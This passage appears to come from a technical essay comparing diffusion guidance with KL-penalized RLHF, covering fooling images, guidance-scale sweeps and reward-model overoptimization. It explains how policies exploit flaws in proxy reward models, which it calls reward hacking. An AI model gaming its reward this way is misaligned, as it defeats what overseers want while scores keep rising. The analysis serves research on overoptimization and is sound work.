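Nguyen and colleagues suspected that DGN-AM lacked variety because its prior over codes was crude, and in the Plug and Play study they tried to learn a better one. They used denoising autoencoders, networks that take a corrupted input and return a cleaned-up version. The difference between the network's output and its input approximates the gradient of ln *p*(*x*), which appears in the first term of the rule.

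They first tried an autoencoder for pixels, but the images grew blurrier over time and hardly changed in hundreds of steps. A separate autoencoder for codes made the program move between images faster, but the images were no better than DGN-AM's. The images became sharper and much more varied once they reused the generator itself, together with the network that had produced its codes, as the autoencoder. When they removed the learned prior, the program got stuck on one picture of a planetarium. With a small prior weight it moved from one planetarium to another, and with too large a weight it drifted to generic images of other things.

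Nguyen and colleagues got their best results with weights of 10⁻⁵ for the prior, 1 for the objective and 10⁻¹⁷ for the noise. So little noise has almost no effect, so by the Langevin standard the method is closer to a search than to a sampler. The variety in their images presumably came from different starting points and from a path that never settled. The images were still much less varied than real photographs, scoring 0.23 on a measure of similarity between images of the same class, compared with 0.10 for real ones. A separate classifier recognized 60 percent of their images and 76 percent of real ones.

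The generator could also produce images outside its training categories, so a learned prior need not limit a system to those categories. It had learned from ImageNet, which mostly shows objects, but when the researchers attached a classifier for 205 kinds of places, DGN-AM produced images of ballrooms and jail cells, and the newer method produced images of alleys and hotel rooms. Nguyen and colleagues think this works because the codes represent fairly general visual features.

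This flexibility also lets a strange objective produce strange images, so the protection a prior gives depends partly on the objective. In the DGN-AM paper, Nguyen and colleagues trained classifiers on some ordinary photographs and some that had been cut into quarters and rearranged, recoloured or blurred. They kept the same generator, which had been trained only on ordinary photographs, but the images it produced for the altered classes were also cut up, miscoloured or blurred. When the Plug and Play researchers replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, they got some fooling images, which people couldn't recognize but whose captions scored highly. They thought the captioning network was easy to fool and might need further priors.

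### What guidance samples from

Diffusion guidance adds its adjustment while the image is still partly noise, and this is where it departs from the formula. The tilted distribution weights each finished image *x*₀ by *p*(*c*|*x*₀)^*w*. To sample from it exactly, the program would have to weight a noisy image *x*ₜ by the average of *p*(*c*|*x*₀)^*w* over all the finished images it might become. Guidance averages the classifier's probability first and raises the result to the power *w* afterwards:

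$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(c\mid x_0)^w \,\big|\, x_t\big] \;\neq\; \big(\mathbb{E}\big[\,p(c\mid x_0) \,\big|\, x_t\big]\big)^w \quad \text{in general.}$$

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) derives this mismatch, which disappears at *w* = 0 and *w* = 1. For example, one noisy image might be equally likely to become either of two finished images, to which the classifier assigns dog probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while a second can only become images with a dog probability of 0.5. At *w* = 5, guidance gives both noisy images a weight of 0.5⁵, or about 0.03, ignoring the chance that the first becomes the image with a dog probability of 0.9. The correct weight for the first is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.1⁵, or about 0.30, which is more than nine times as large.

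Moufad, Janati and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Gibbs-like Guidance*, worked out what is missing. The logarithm of the ratio between the correct weight and the guidance weight equals (*w* − 1) times a Rényi divergence. This quantity measures how much the label changes the distribution of finished images that *x*ₜ might become. Adding its gradient to the guided direction gives the correct one:

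$$\nabla \ln q_t(x_t) = \big[\text{guided direction}\big] + (w-1)\,\nabla R_w(x_t).$$

Moufad and colleagues describe the extra term as a repulsive force. It pushes toward noisy images for which the label still makes a large difference, which keeps paths from crowding together too early. In a one-dimensional simulation without it, the guided paths collapsed onto a single cluster and missed others that should have been common. They also proved that the term vanishes as the noise approaches zero, since an almost finished image can only become one final image. The term matters at medium and high noise, when the program settles the picture's layout.

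A diffusion model's denoiser estimates the finished image from a noisy one. Moufad and colleagues show, with a simple Gaussian example, that the denoisers used in guidance need not be the correct ones for the tilted distribution or for any other distribution. They propose generating an image with little or no guidance, then repeatedly adding a modest amount of noise and removing it with strong guidance. With the larger of their two ImageNet models, this method covered more of the variety in real images (the measure rose from 0.65 to 0.68) without making the images less realistic.

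Chen and colleagues compared the guided distribution with the tilted one on two overlapping clusters of points in a plane, where they could calculate both. As *w* grew, the tilted distribution moved only slightly away from the overlap, while the guided points moved further and bunched more tightly. At *w* = 5, some guided points landed where the original data had very low probability. For the same average log-probability of the label, the guided distribution also had a larger KL divergence from the prior. This must be true if the two distributions differ, because the tilted distribution has the smallest possible divergence for a given average reward.

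They found a similar failure in a large image generator. When prompted for a photo of four cups at a constant guidance strength of 9, the generator turned a vague dark patch into a fifth cup early on, and the later steps only sharpened that cup. A schedule with weaker guidance at the start left the patch vague for longer, and the finished picture had four cups.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, give an exact formula for guidance when the starting noise is the only source of randomness:

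$$\hat p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid c)^w\; e^{-\frac{1}{2}w(w-1)\,D(x)}.$$

Here *D*(*x*) adds up the squared differences between the gradients with and without the label, along the path that leads to image *x*. Guidance therefore produces an image less often than it should when these gradients differ greatly along its path. The factor *w*(*w* − 1) is 2 at *w* = 2 and 20 at *w* = 5, but the correction doesn't grow exactly in proportion to it, because the path also changes with *w*.

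Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, analysed a model in which the version without labels is only a coarse approximation, as they think it is in practice. Guidance then exaggerates the features of each cluster and draws samples toward one central image, the one produced by a starting noise of zero. This collapse has a limit however strong the guidance is, so guidance is not a search for a single peak. They tested FLUX, an image generator, on prompts whose pictures split about evenly between two versions, such as a subject facing left or right. Stronger guidance made one version more common, but some variety remained. They also describe a 2024 result by Bradley and Nakkiran that two standard samplers, one deterministic and one random, produce different distributions at the same guidance scale.

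Ho and Salimans caution that guidance may not follow the gradient of any actual classifier, so there may be no reward that it optimizes. If it followed a true gradient, the changes in score along any path that starts and ends at the same image would add up to zero. But guidance uses the difference between two learned estimates, so the changes might add up to an apparent gain. In that case, no assignment of scores to images could match the directions guidance follows. RLHF doesn't have this problem, because its reward model gives every finished reply a definite score.

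### Policies that stop before the optimum

Trained policies miss the tilted distribution for other reasons. The derivation of that distribution showed that a policy's penalized score falls short of the maximum by β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses the same relation. When β is small, a policy can therefore score close to the maximum and still be far from the optimal policy. At β = 0.01, a policy that scores 0.01 below the maximum has a KL divergence of 1 nat from the optimal policy.

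A model that falls short of its target distribution can give better results than the target would. Suppose developers train the medical chatbot at β = 1 but stop when its replies have only reached the mixture that would be optimal at β = 4. The chatbot is then 0.99 nats from its target, and its average true value is 0.55, compared with −5.37 for the target. Someone who tested this chatbot might conclude that β = 1 was a safe setting, when the protection came from stopping early.

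Training also uses a limited sample of replies. In the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy writes replies, a reward model scores them, and gradient steps of limited size adjust the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimizer, with several components besides the KL penalty. If the policy gives a dangerous reply one time in a million, 100,000 sampled replies have about a 90 percent chance of not including it, and training cannot directly reward a reply it hasn't sampled. But because one network produces all the replies, rewarding a confident tone elsewhere could still make the dangerous reply more common without anyone having seen it.

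### What carries over from images

The findings on fooling images apply best to reward models, because a reward model can be as unreliable as a classifier far from its training examples, and because the explanation doesn't depend on a particular sampler. The altered-photograph experiment probably applies too, at least as a warning that a flexible prior can produce outputs that reflect an objective's peculiarities.

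DGN-AM repeats compositions because it searches for a peak, so this repetition does not carry over to a chatbot trained with a KL penalty. If such a chatbot keeps giving the same answer, the cause must be something else, such as a very small β, a reward that strongly favours that answer, or imperfect training. The fifth cup is also poor evidence about the optimum of RLHF. RLHF rewards finished replies, so the optimal policy weights each partial reply by the average of exp(*r*/β) over its possible endings, an average that guidance gets wrong.

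Neither image guidance nor KL-penalized training reliably produces the distribution in its formula. This makes it even more doubtful that guidance scales can be converted into KL penalty weights, which is already doubtful when the systems have different rewards and priors. Pictures look best at a middle guidance scale, which is a good reason to expect something similar in language models, but it has to be checked there. For a trained policy, the KL divergence reached from the reference is a better measure of optimization pressure than the penalty weight β. Developers can estimate this divergence by sampling replies from the policy and averaging each reply's log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference.

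## What happens to images as the objective gains on the prior?

As the guidance scale rises, images first improve, then become more alike and take on garish colours. A classifier's score for them rises throughout, so only another measure shows the decline.

### Images with no prior

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) coined the term "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They took a classifier trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and searched for images it would label with high confidence. Their program made random changes to a collection of images and kept whichever version scored highest for each class. When it changed pixels one by one, the median confidence was only about 22 percent after 20,000 rounds, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored 99 percent or more. When it built images out of regular patterns instead, the median reached 88 percent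 after 5,000 rounds, about the same as for real photographs. People could not recognize the images produced by either method.

Once viewers knew the label, they could often see which features had produced the score. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. A classifier only has to tell classes apart, so a feature that no other class shares can be enough for a high score. Repeating the feature often raised the score a little more. The same pattern-building method had already produced recognizable pictures on a website where human visitors chose which images to breed from, so these images were unrecognizable because a classifier had replaced the human judges.

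The researchers tried to make a classifier for handwritten digits harder to fool by adding the fooling images to its training data as an extra class. The retrained network recognized those images, but a new search found others that fooled it, even after many rounds of retraining.

People who used activation maximization to study networks needed images they could interpret, so they added hand-made restraints called regularizers. For example, they blurred the image slightly between steps, or penalized extreme pixel values and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) introduced several regularizers and obtained clearer pictures. A regularizer is a crude prior. It favours smooth images because most photographs are smooth, but it contains no information about dogs. *Feature Visualization*, a later guide, warns that optimization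 generally produces a single extreme example of whatever activates a unit. The learned priors of the previous section replaced these restraints, and diffusion models then made it easy to vary the balance between objective and prior continuously.

### The guidance sweep

Researchers usually judge the results with two measures, both based on Inception, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs. The Inception Score uses its label probabilities. If *p*(*y*|*x*) is the probability of label *y* for image *x*, and *p*(*y*) is the average over all generated images, then

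$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big).$$

The score is high when the network classifies each image with confidence and the images cover many labels. With 1,000 labels, the maximum is 1,000. A generator could reach it by repeatedly producing the same very clear picture for each class, so the score hardly measures variety within a class. It also doesn't involve comparing the images with real photographs.

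The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, does use real photographs. It takes a list of features from a late layer of Inception for each image, then compares the means μ and covariances Σ of these features between real (*r*) and generated (*g*) images:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. With only one feature, FID is the squared difference between the means of the real and generated images plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. Suppose real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature. A generator with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 scores 0.25, and so does one with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Excellent images that are too similar can therefore score as badly as varied images that are all somewhat off.

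Ho and Salimans generated 50,000 images at each of many guidance strengths. These are some of their results for ImageNet at 128×128 pixels with 256 denoising steps. Their guidance strength equals *w* − 1.

| *w* | Strength in their paper | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 7.27 | 82 |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 4.53 | 106 |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 2.43 | 158 |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 7.86 | 298 |
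| 3.0 | 2.0 | 15.93 | 377 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 21.53 | 421 |

A little extra guidance cuts FID to a third of its original value. By *w* = 2 that improvement is gone, and at *w* = 5 FID is about three times as high as with no extra guidance. The Inception Score rises at every step. This is roughly what we should expect, because the expected log-probability of the label can never fall as the distribution is tilted more strongly towards it, and the Inception Score rewards much the same property. Ho and Salimans remark that the score rewards easily classified images by design. Someone who saw only the Inception Scores would choose *w* = 5 and would probably want to try stronger guidance.

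The useful range of *w* can be very narrow. In their best-performing model for 64×64 images, FID fell from 1.80 to 1.55 at *w* = 1.1, then rose to 2.04 at *w* = 1.2.

### Sameness and saturated colours

The pictures at *w* = 5 recognizably match their labels, often more clearly than the unguided ones do, so they are not fooling images. But they lack variety and their colours are too strong. Ho and Salimans illustrate the loss of variety with three overlapping clusters of points, one per class. As guidance increases, each cluster moves away from the other two and shrinks into a region where its label is unambiguous.

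Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, describe the same movement as a push away from the classifier's decision boundary, where it is unsure between labels. This works if the boundary is in the right place. When they swapped in a simpler, less accurate classifier but kept the diffusion model and starting noise fixed, the generated points followed entirely different paths, and at *w* = 1 many points meant for one class ended up in the other. They conclude that a thoroughly misleading classifier can make the results arbitrarily bad. A good prior did not prevent these errors, because the misplaced points were realistic members of the wrong class.

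*Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues, 2024) found that strong guidance pulls generated photographs toward a few "template images" per prompt. At a low guidance scale, the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced varied but fuzzy pictures. Raising the scale made them crisp but also changed their composition, simplified their layout and oversaturated their colours.

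### Separating quality from variety

Most of this damage comes from the early denoising steps, when guidance settles an image's layout too soon. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore switched guidance on only at middle noise levels and left *w* at 1 elsewhere. With their largest ImageNet model at 512×512 pixels, the best FID improved from 1.81 to 1.40, with guidance active in 6 of the 32 steps. The gain came mainly from recall, the share of real images that resemble something the generator makes. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, barely changed. The method also allowed much higher guidance scales. For Stable Diffusion XL, they chose *w* = 16 by eye and applied it in half of the steps.

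So part of the apparent tradeoff between quality and variety comes from applying guidance at the wrong time. In *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024), Karras, Aittala and colleagues argued that much of the quality improvement from guidance has nothing to do with the label. Training penalizes a diffusion model severely for giving a real photograph too little probability, but much less for giving some probability to unrealistic images. A network of limited size therefore spreads its probability too widely, and some of its samples are broken images from regions it never learned well.

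The model without labels has a harder task, so its distribution is even more spread out. Classifier-free guidance moves images toward higher values of *p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*). This ratio is low where the image fits the label badly, but also where this weaker model gives too much probability to broken images, so guidance removes those images as a side effect.

To isolate this effect, Karras and colleagues replaced the model without labels by a smaller, less trained model that received the same label. They call this autoguidance. If *p*₁ is the good model and *p*₀ the bad one, the method aims at

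$$p_w(x\mid c) \;\propto\; p_1(x\mid c)\left[\frac{p_1(x\mid c)}{p_0(x\mid c)}\right]^{w-1}.$$

Both models receive the label, so the ratio mostly reflects the difference in quality. With a small ImageNet model at 512×512 pixels, FID was 2.56 without guidance, 2.23 with ordinary guidance, 1.68 with guidance at middle noise levels, and 1.34 with autoguidance. The largest model reached 1.25. Autoguidance also works without labels, where it reduced FID from 11.67 to 3.86.

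The guiding model has to be flawed in the same way as the model it guides. The researchers damaged a good model by randomly switching off 5 percent of its units, which raised its FID to 4.98. They then guided it with a copy that had 10 percent switched off and an FID of 15.00. Guidance lowered the FID to 2.55, matching the undamaged original. When they instead damaged the guiding copy by adding noise to its inputs, guidance did not help.

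This matters for the hopeful argument, in which the prior guards against errors in the objective. In these experiments, guidance also compensates for errors in the *prior*, which probably explains some of the improvement between *w* = 1 and *w* = 1.3 in the sweep. A mild objective might similarly remove some of the foolish actions from a learned model of human behaviour. But this benefit should shrink as priors improve, because it comes from correcting their errors. Ordinary guidance lowered the small model's FID by 0.33 and the largest model's by only 0.10.

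A third approach is to learn the guidance scale. *Learn to Guide Your Diffusion Model* (Galashov, Pokle and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to choose the scale separately for each label and noise level, so that guided images would match real ones after some noise was added to both. On ImageNet at 64×64 pixels, FID was 4.46 with no extra guidance, 2.40 with the best constant scale (*w* = 1.25), 2.11 with guidance at middle noise levels and 1.99 with learned scales. The learned scales varied widely between classes. Prairie chickens got no extra guidance, while paintbrushes got a lot of it over an unusually long stretch of the process. On a collection of celebrity faces, learned scales improved on the unguided model, but no constant scale did.

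### Preference scores on newer generators

People who build text-to-image systems now rely less on the Inception Score and more on preference models, which learn from human choices between pictures much as a chatbot's reward model learns from choices between replies. These scores have the same weakness. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports the scores of a widely used preference model, HPS v2, for Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of an astronaut riding a horse:

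| *w* | 5.5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS v2 score | 31.45 | 32.23 | 32.57 | 32.60 |

The pictures visibly deteriorate over this range. Across a larger set of prompts, two other common scores also kept rising up to *w* = 20. The paper's explanation is that people like vivid colours and pictures that match the prompt, so a model trained on their choices overrates pictures with too much of both. A score based only on how a picture looks, regardless of the prompt, was less affected.

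The same researchers designed a guidance method to exploit this. It randomly deletes words from the prompt and guides the image away from the shortened prompt. On one set of prompts, HPS v2 scored its images above those made with ordinary guidance 62 percent of the time. Most of the method's effect was to strengthen guidance from 5.5 to the equivalent of about 8.3, and it won only 48 percent of the time against ordinary guidance at that scale. Several published methods lost much of their advantage in the same comparison, though one still won clearly.

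*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) also found that four preference models gave higher scores to more attractive faces, even when the caption was only "a photo of a face". Several of these models started from CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a text. CLIP itself did not show the pattern, so the bias probably came from the human choices the models were trained on. If so, the objective reflects a real preference in what people pick, but not one they would want applied to every picture of a face.

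Newer generators also lack variety. In *Initialization is Half the Battle*, Li, Liu and Kawaguchi (2026) used Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make four pictures for each of 500 prompts, and estimated that an average of 1.80 of the four were effectively different. Guidance at middle noise levels raised that average to 1.96, while the prompt-matching score fell only from 34.04 to 33.92. Choosing better starting noise raised the average from 1.80 to 1.86 with almost no change in the score. Their method for choosing noise avoids starting points where the prompt already makes a large difference to the first estimate of the picture, because paths from such points tend to end in the same image.

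### What counts as the best setting

FID is lowest when the generated images have the same statistics as real ones, and an exact model would already achieve that at *w* = 1. The dip at *w* = 1.3 in the sweep therefore reflects errors in the model or the sampler. Galashov and colleagues make the same point, and conclude that guidance corrects an approximation. FID is also expected to rise at high *w*, because a generator that makes only the most typical malamutes cannot match the statistics of all malamutes. A middle setting therefore scores best partly because of how FID is defined.

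The best guidance setting depends on the measure. For the largest model of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, ordinary guidance gave the best FID at *w* = 1.2, but a version of FID based on a different network's features was best at 1.7. People who choose the scale by eye usually set it much higher. Galashov and colleagues compared pictures made from captions at a strength of 7.5, or about *w* = 8.5, with pictures made with no extra guidance. (The conversion is approximate because they guided away from a description of ugly, blurry pictures instead of an empty prompt.) With guidance, FID worsened from 24.74 to 31.2, while the CLIP score for matching the caption rose from 0.278 to 0.306. Which result is better depends on whether someone wants one good picture of a scene or a faithful sample of all such scenes.

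A better test needs a target other than the objective or general resemblance to the training data. Filling in missing parts of a photograph provides one, because the researcher has the original. In *Learned End-to-End Guidance Schedules for Diffusion Models*, Barthakur, Niepert and Chamon (2026) guided a diffusion model to match the visible part of each picture, then compared the result with the whole original. A very strong constant guidance scale produced saturated, unrealistic faces without matching the visible part any better. They also trained a schedule of scales to improve the match. As this training continued, the finished pictures on some tasks moved closer to the originals and then further away. They describe this as a form of reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways that defeat its purpose. It occurred mostly with 100 denoising steps and not with 25, and either stopping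 training early or penalizing large scales reduced it. This is better support for a middle optimum than the FID curve, because a picture does not score better against the original just for being typical.

### What carries over to human values

The second step of the hopeful argument, that a middle setting works well for images, is reasonably well supported. Unguided pictures are often fuzzy or broken, strongly guided ones are garish and repetitive, and people can see that those in between are better. The prior also changes how the system fails. Optimizing an image of a dog against a classifier alone produces static or stitching patterns, while a diffusion model with too much guidance still produces a recognizable dog.

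The low FID values add less to this than they seem to. The equivalent for an agent would measure how closely its behaviour matches the human behaviour it learned from. An agent could score perfectly by imitating people, but the hope was for something better than the prior alone would bring about. The preference scores are meant to capture what people want, and they kept rising while the pictures got worse.

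The gradual decline is not very reassuring either, because FID compares averages over 50,000 images, and one monstrous image would barely change it. That is acceptable for images, but in the earlier medical chatbot example, nearly all the harm came from a reply that at first appeared only one time in a thousand. A measure like FID would have missed that reply until it became common.

The loss of variety somewhat resembles Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, which repeats itself endlessly. The resemblance is limited because much of the loss comes from guidance in the noisiest steps, where it can be removed with little harm. Still, none of the scores that reward a good match to the label or prompt showed that variety was disappearing, and people noticed it by looking at many pictures side by side.

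According to the learned scales, prairie chickens need no extra guidance and paintbrushes need a lot. If an agent's decisions vary in the same way, a single β for all of them would probably hold it back too much in some and too little in others. Galashov and colleagues could tune the scale for each class because they had real photographs of every class to compare with, but nobody has a similar collection of decisions made with the right values.

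## What happens to language models as they move away from the reference policy?

As training moves a language model away from its reference policy, its replies usually get better at first. In many experiments they later get worse, even though the proxy reward keeps rising. How far the model can move before the decline starts depends on the reward model and on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. The KL penalty limits how far the language model moves, but in the best-known experiment it did not make the replies better at a given distance.

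### A reward model in place of people

To observe overoptimization, researchers need to know the true value of replies throughout training, and asking people that often is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and treated its scores, called gold reward, as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and checked the gold reward of its replies.

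They optimized the proxy reward using reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger *n* means more optimization pressure, and the KL divergence from the reference grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*.

Under both methods the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the reference, and count gold reward from the reference policy's average. Two simple curves then fit the results:

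$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d).$$

The coefficient *a* describes the initial gain and *b* how quickly it erodes. Both can differ between the two methods and between reward models. Gao and colleagues found these forms by trying several, and the second cannot be right very close to the reference, where its slope is infinite. But the first, which they chose using data up to *n* = 1,000 (about 6 nats), correctly predicted later results up to *n* = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

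The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. This second peak is very sensitive to *b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.5, for instance, it occurs at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, with a gold reward of 1.36. Lowering *b* to 0.4 moves it to 20 nats and raises the gold reward to 1.79.

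Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b*, so policies could move further from the reference before their gold reward peaked, and the peak was higher. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

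Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true value mainly to replies unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where length helps. Random noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true value *X* plus independent noise *Z*, and both are normally distributed. The expected true value of replies with a given proxy reward then rises by Var(*X*)/(Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)) for each extra unit of that reward. This ratio is less than one, so the proxy exaggerates the improvement, but it is never negative.

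Image quality as measured by FID followed a curve of the same shape. But FID has to worsen once guidance makes images too typical. Gold reward stands for what people want, and in principle it could keep rising even as a policy moves very far from its reference. Its fall is therefore better evidence of overoptimization than the FID curve is.

Gold reward is only a stand-in for human judgment. One of the test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With *n* = 10, the best-scoring reply under a small proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. With *n* = 100, it was a remark about tornadoes, with a gold reward of −0.34. With *n* = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold reward of 0.55, higher than that of "A sponge". The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the model that labelled its data, and leaves out any errors that human raters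 would make.

### Does the penalty do more than stop training early?

Gao and colleagues used no KL penalty in most of their reinforcement learning runs. When they varied the penalty's coefficient, β, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference. A larger β made the policy settle closer to the reference, where its gold reward was about the same as that of an unpenalized policy at the same distance. They concluded that the penalty acts like early stopping, but warned that this result might be particularly sensitive to training settings.

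The KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL divergence. This fits the theory, because the tilted distribution has the highest average proxy reward of any policy at the same KL divergence from the prior. But the penalty did not measurably increase the gold reward at a given divergence.

This weakens the parallel with guidance in one respect. The guidance scale *w* changes which images come out, but the program removes all the noise at every setting, so guidance does not work by stopping early. If the result of Gao and colleagues holds generally, the protection in language model training comes from ending up at a moderate distance from the reference policy, and a developer could get it just as well by monitoring the KL divergence and stopping at that distance. The hopeful argument could still hold, since it requires only some restraint that works, but without the suggestion that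 weighing reward against the prior through a KL penalty picks out better replies.

More recent work with a different training method is at least compatible with the early-stopping account. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing models with online direct preference optimization, which updates a policy from pairs of its own replies and also uses a coefficient β to tie the policy to a reference. A smaller language model judged the pairs, and a larger one, trained on the votes of Reddit readers, was the gold judge. The researchers rated the policies on the Elo scale, which turns wins and losses into a rating. The highest gold rating was 357 at β = 0.1 and 1,122 at β = 0.002, the weakest penalty they tried. The corresponding KL divergences were only about 0.06 and 0.89 nats, though the researchers do not treat these figures, which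 come from smoothed records, as precise. In these runs the policies were apparently still on the rising part of the curve, where a strong penalty mainly prevents improvement.

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when a fixed rule can check the answer, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) report in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that a policy exploiting a flaw in the reward often sits on a sharp peak, where a small change in the reply changes the score a lot. Their alternative therefore penalizes steepness to push training towards flatter regions. In their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty, both with learned reward models and with language models as judges. Their theory does not cover a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

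Another alternative is to penalize unfamiliarity directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty from each reply's score before choosing the best of *N*. On a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary best-of-*N* selection became more accurate and then less accurate as *N* grew, while the cautious version kept improving. Both alternatives suggest that the direction a policy moves in matters as well as the distance. Gao and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when they found that reinforcement learning reached a far larger KL divergence than best-of-*N* for a similar improvement, presumably because training also changes much that has no effect on reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods, even if it works well within a single method.

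### How much divergence does the preference data support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model of selection. The model has a large collection of possible replies, whose true values are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each reply is suitable for a given prompt with probability *p*. People have compared *M* pairs of replies, chosen without knowing the prompt or the true values. The reference policy picks a suitable reply without any information about value. A trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference must not exceed *K*.

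Let Δ be the amount by which the trained policy's expected true value exceeds μ. Whatever method the policy uses,

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality between an average under one distribution, an exponential average under another, and the KL divergence between them. Under the reference policy, the true value *R* of the chosen reply is an ordinary draw from the bell curve, so for any positive number *t*,

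$$t\,\Delta \;\le\; K + \ln \mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] \;\le\; K + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\sigma^2.$$

Dividing by *t* and choosing *t* = √(2*K*)/σ, which makes the right-hand side as small as possible, gives Δ ≤ σ√(2*K*).

A dataset of *M* comparisons includes at most 2*M* different replies. It contains no information about any other reply, so choosing a reply outside the dataset gains nothing on average. Of the compared replies, at most 2*pM* are suitable for the prompt on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of the best of about 2*pM* draws, measured from the mean. For a bell curve, this is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)), where the extra 1 accounts for the option of choosing an average reply.

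Aouad and colleagues also show how to get close to this upper bound. They take about √(2*M*) replies, compare every pair, and let the policy favour the highest-ranked suitable reply as far as its budget allows. When the budget and the data are both large, the gain approaches σ√(2 min{*K*, ln(*p*√(2*M*))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the bound.

Their practical rule is that *K* should grow like ln(*pM*). A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. If the data grow a hundredfold, taking *pM* from 1,000 to 100,000, the budget rises from 6.9 to 11.5 nats, an increase of ln 100, or about 4.6. In best-of-*n* sampling, a hundred times more comparisons therefore justify choosing among about a hundred times more replies. The upper bound on the gain rises only from about 3.9σ to 4.9σ, and doubling it from 3.9σ would take about eight billion times more data.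 Even an increase of 4.6 nats may be too large, since the budget that the constructed policy can use, ln(*p*√(2*M*)), rises by only 2.3.

The rule describes where improvement stops, and true value never declines in the theoretical model. There, the proxy reward of a reply is its expected true value given the comparisons, so average proxy reward and average true value are always equal. Beyond the limit, a larger budget doesn't change either average. True value can fall only if the reward model estimates it incorrectly from the data, as real reward models do, and the theory does not predict how large those errors will be.

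In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for the people, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion. The researchers varied *M* from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. They then drew 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold reward that best-of-*N* selection could reach with each proxy. They repeated this after reweighting the same replies to approximate the tilted distribution.

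For the smallest proxy and best-of-*N*, a curve of the form *a* + *b*√(ln *M*) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0 percent for a curve in ln *M*, 80.3 percent for one in √*M* and 57.1 percent for a straight line in *M*. This is strong evidence that the peak grows very slowly with *M*, but √(ln *M*) and ln *M* fit almost equally well for this proxy. The predicted form, √(ln *M*), had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels, though ln *M* then fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy.

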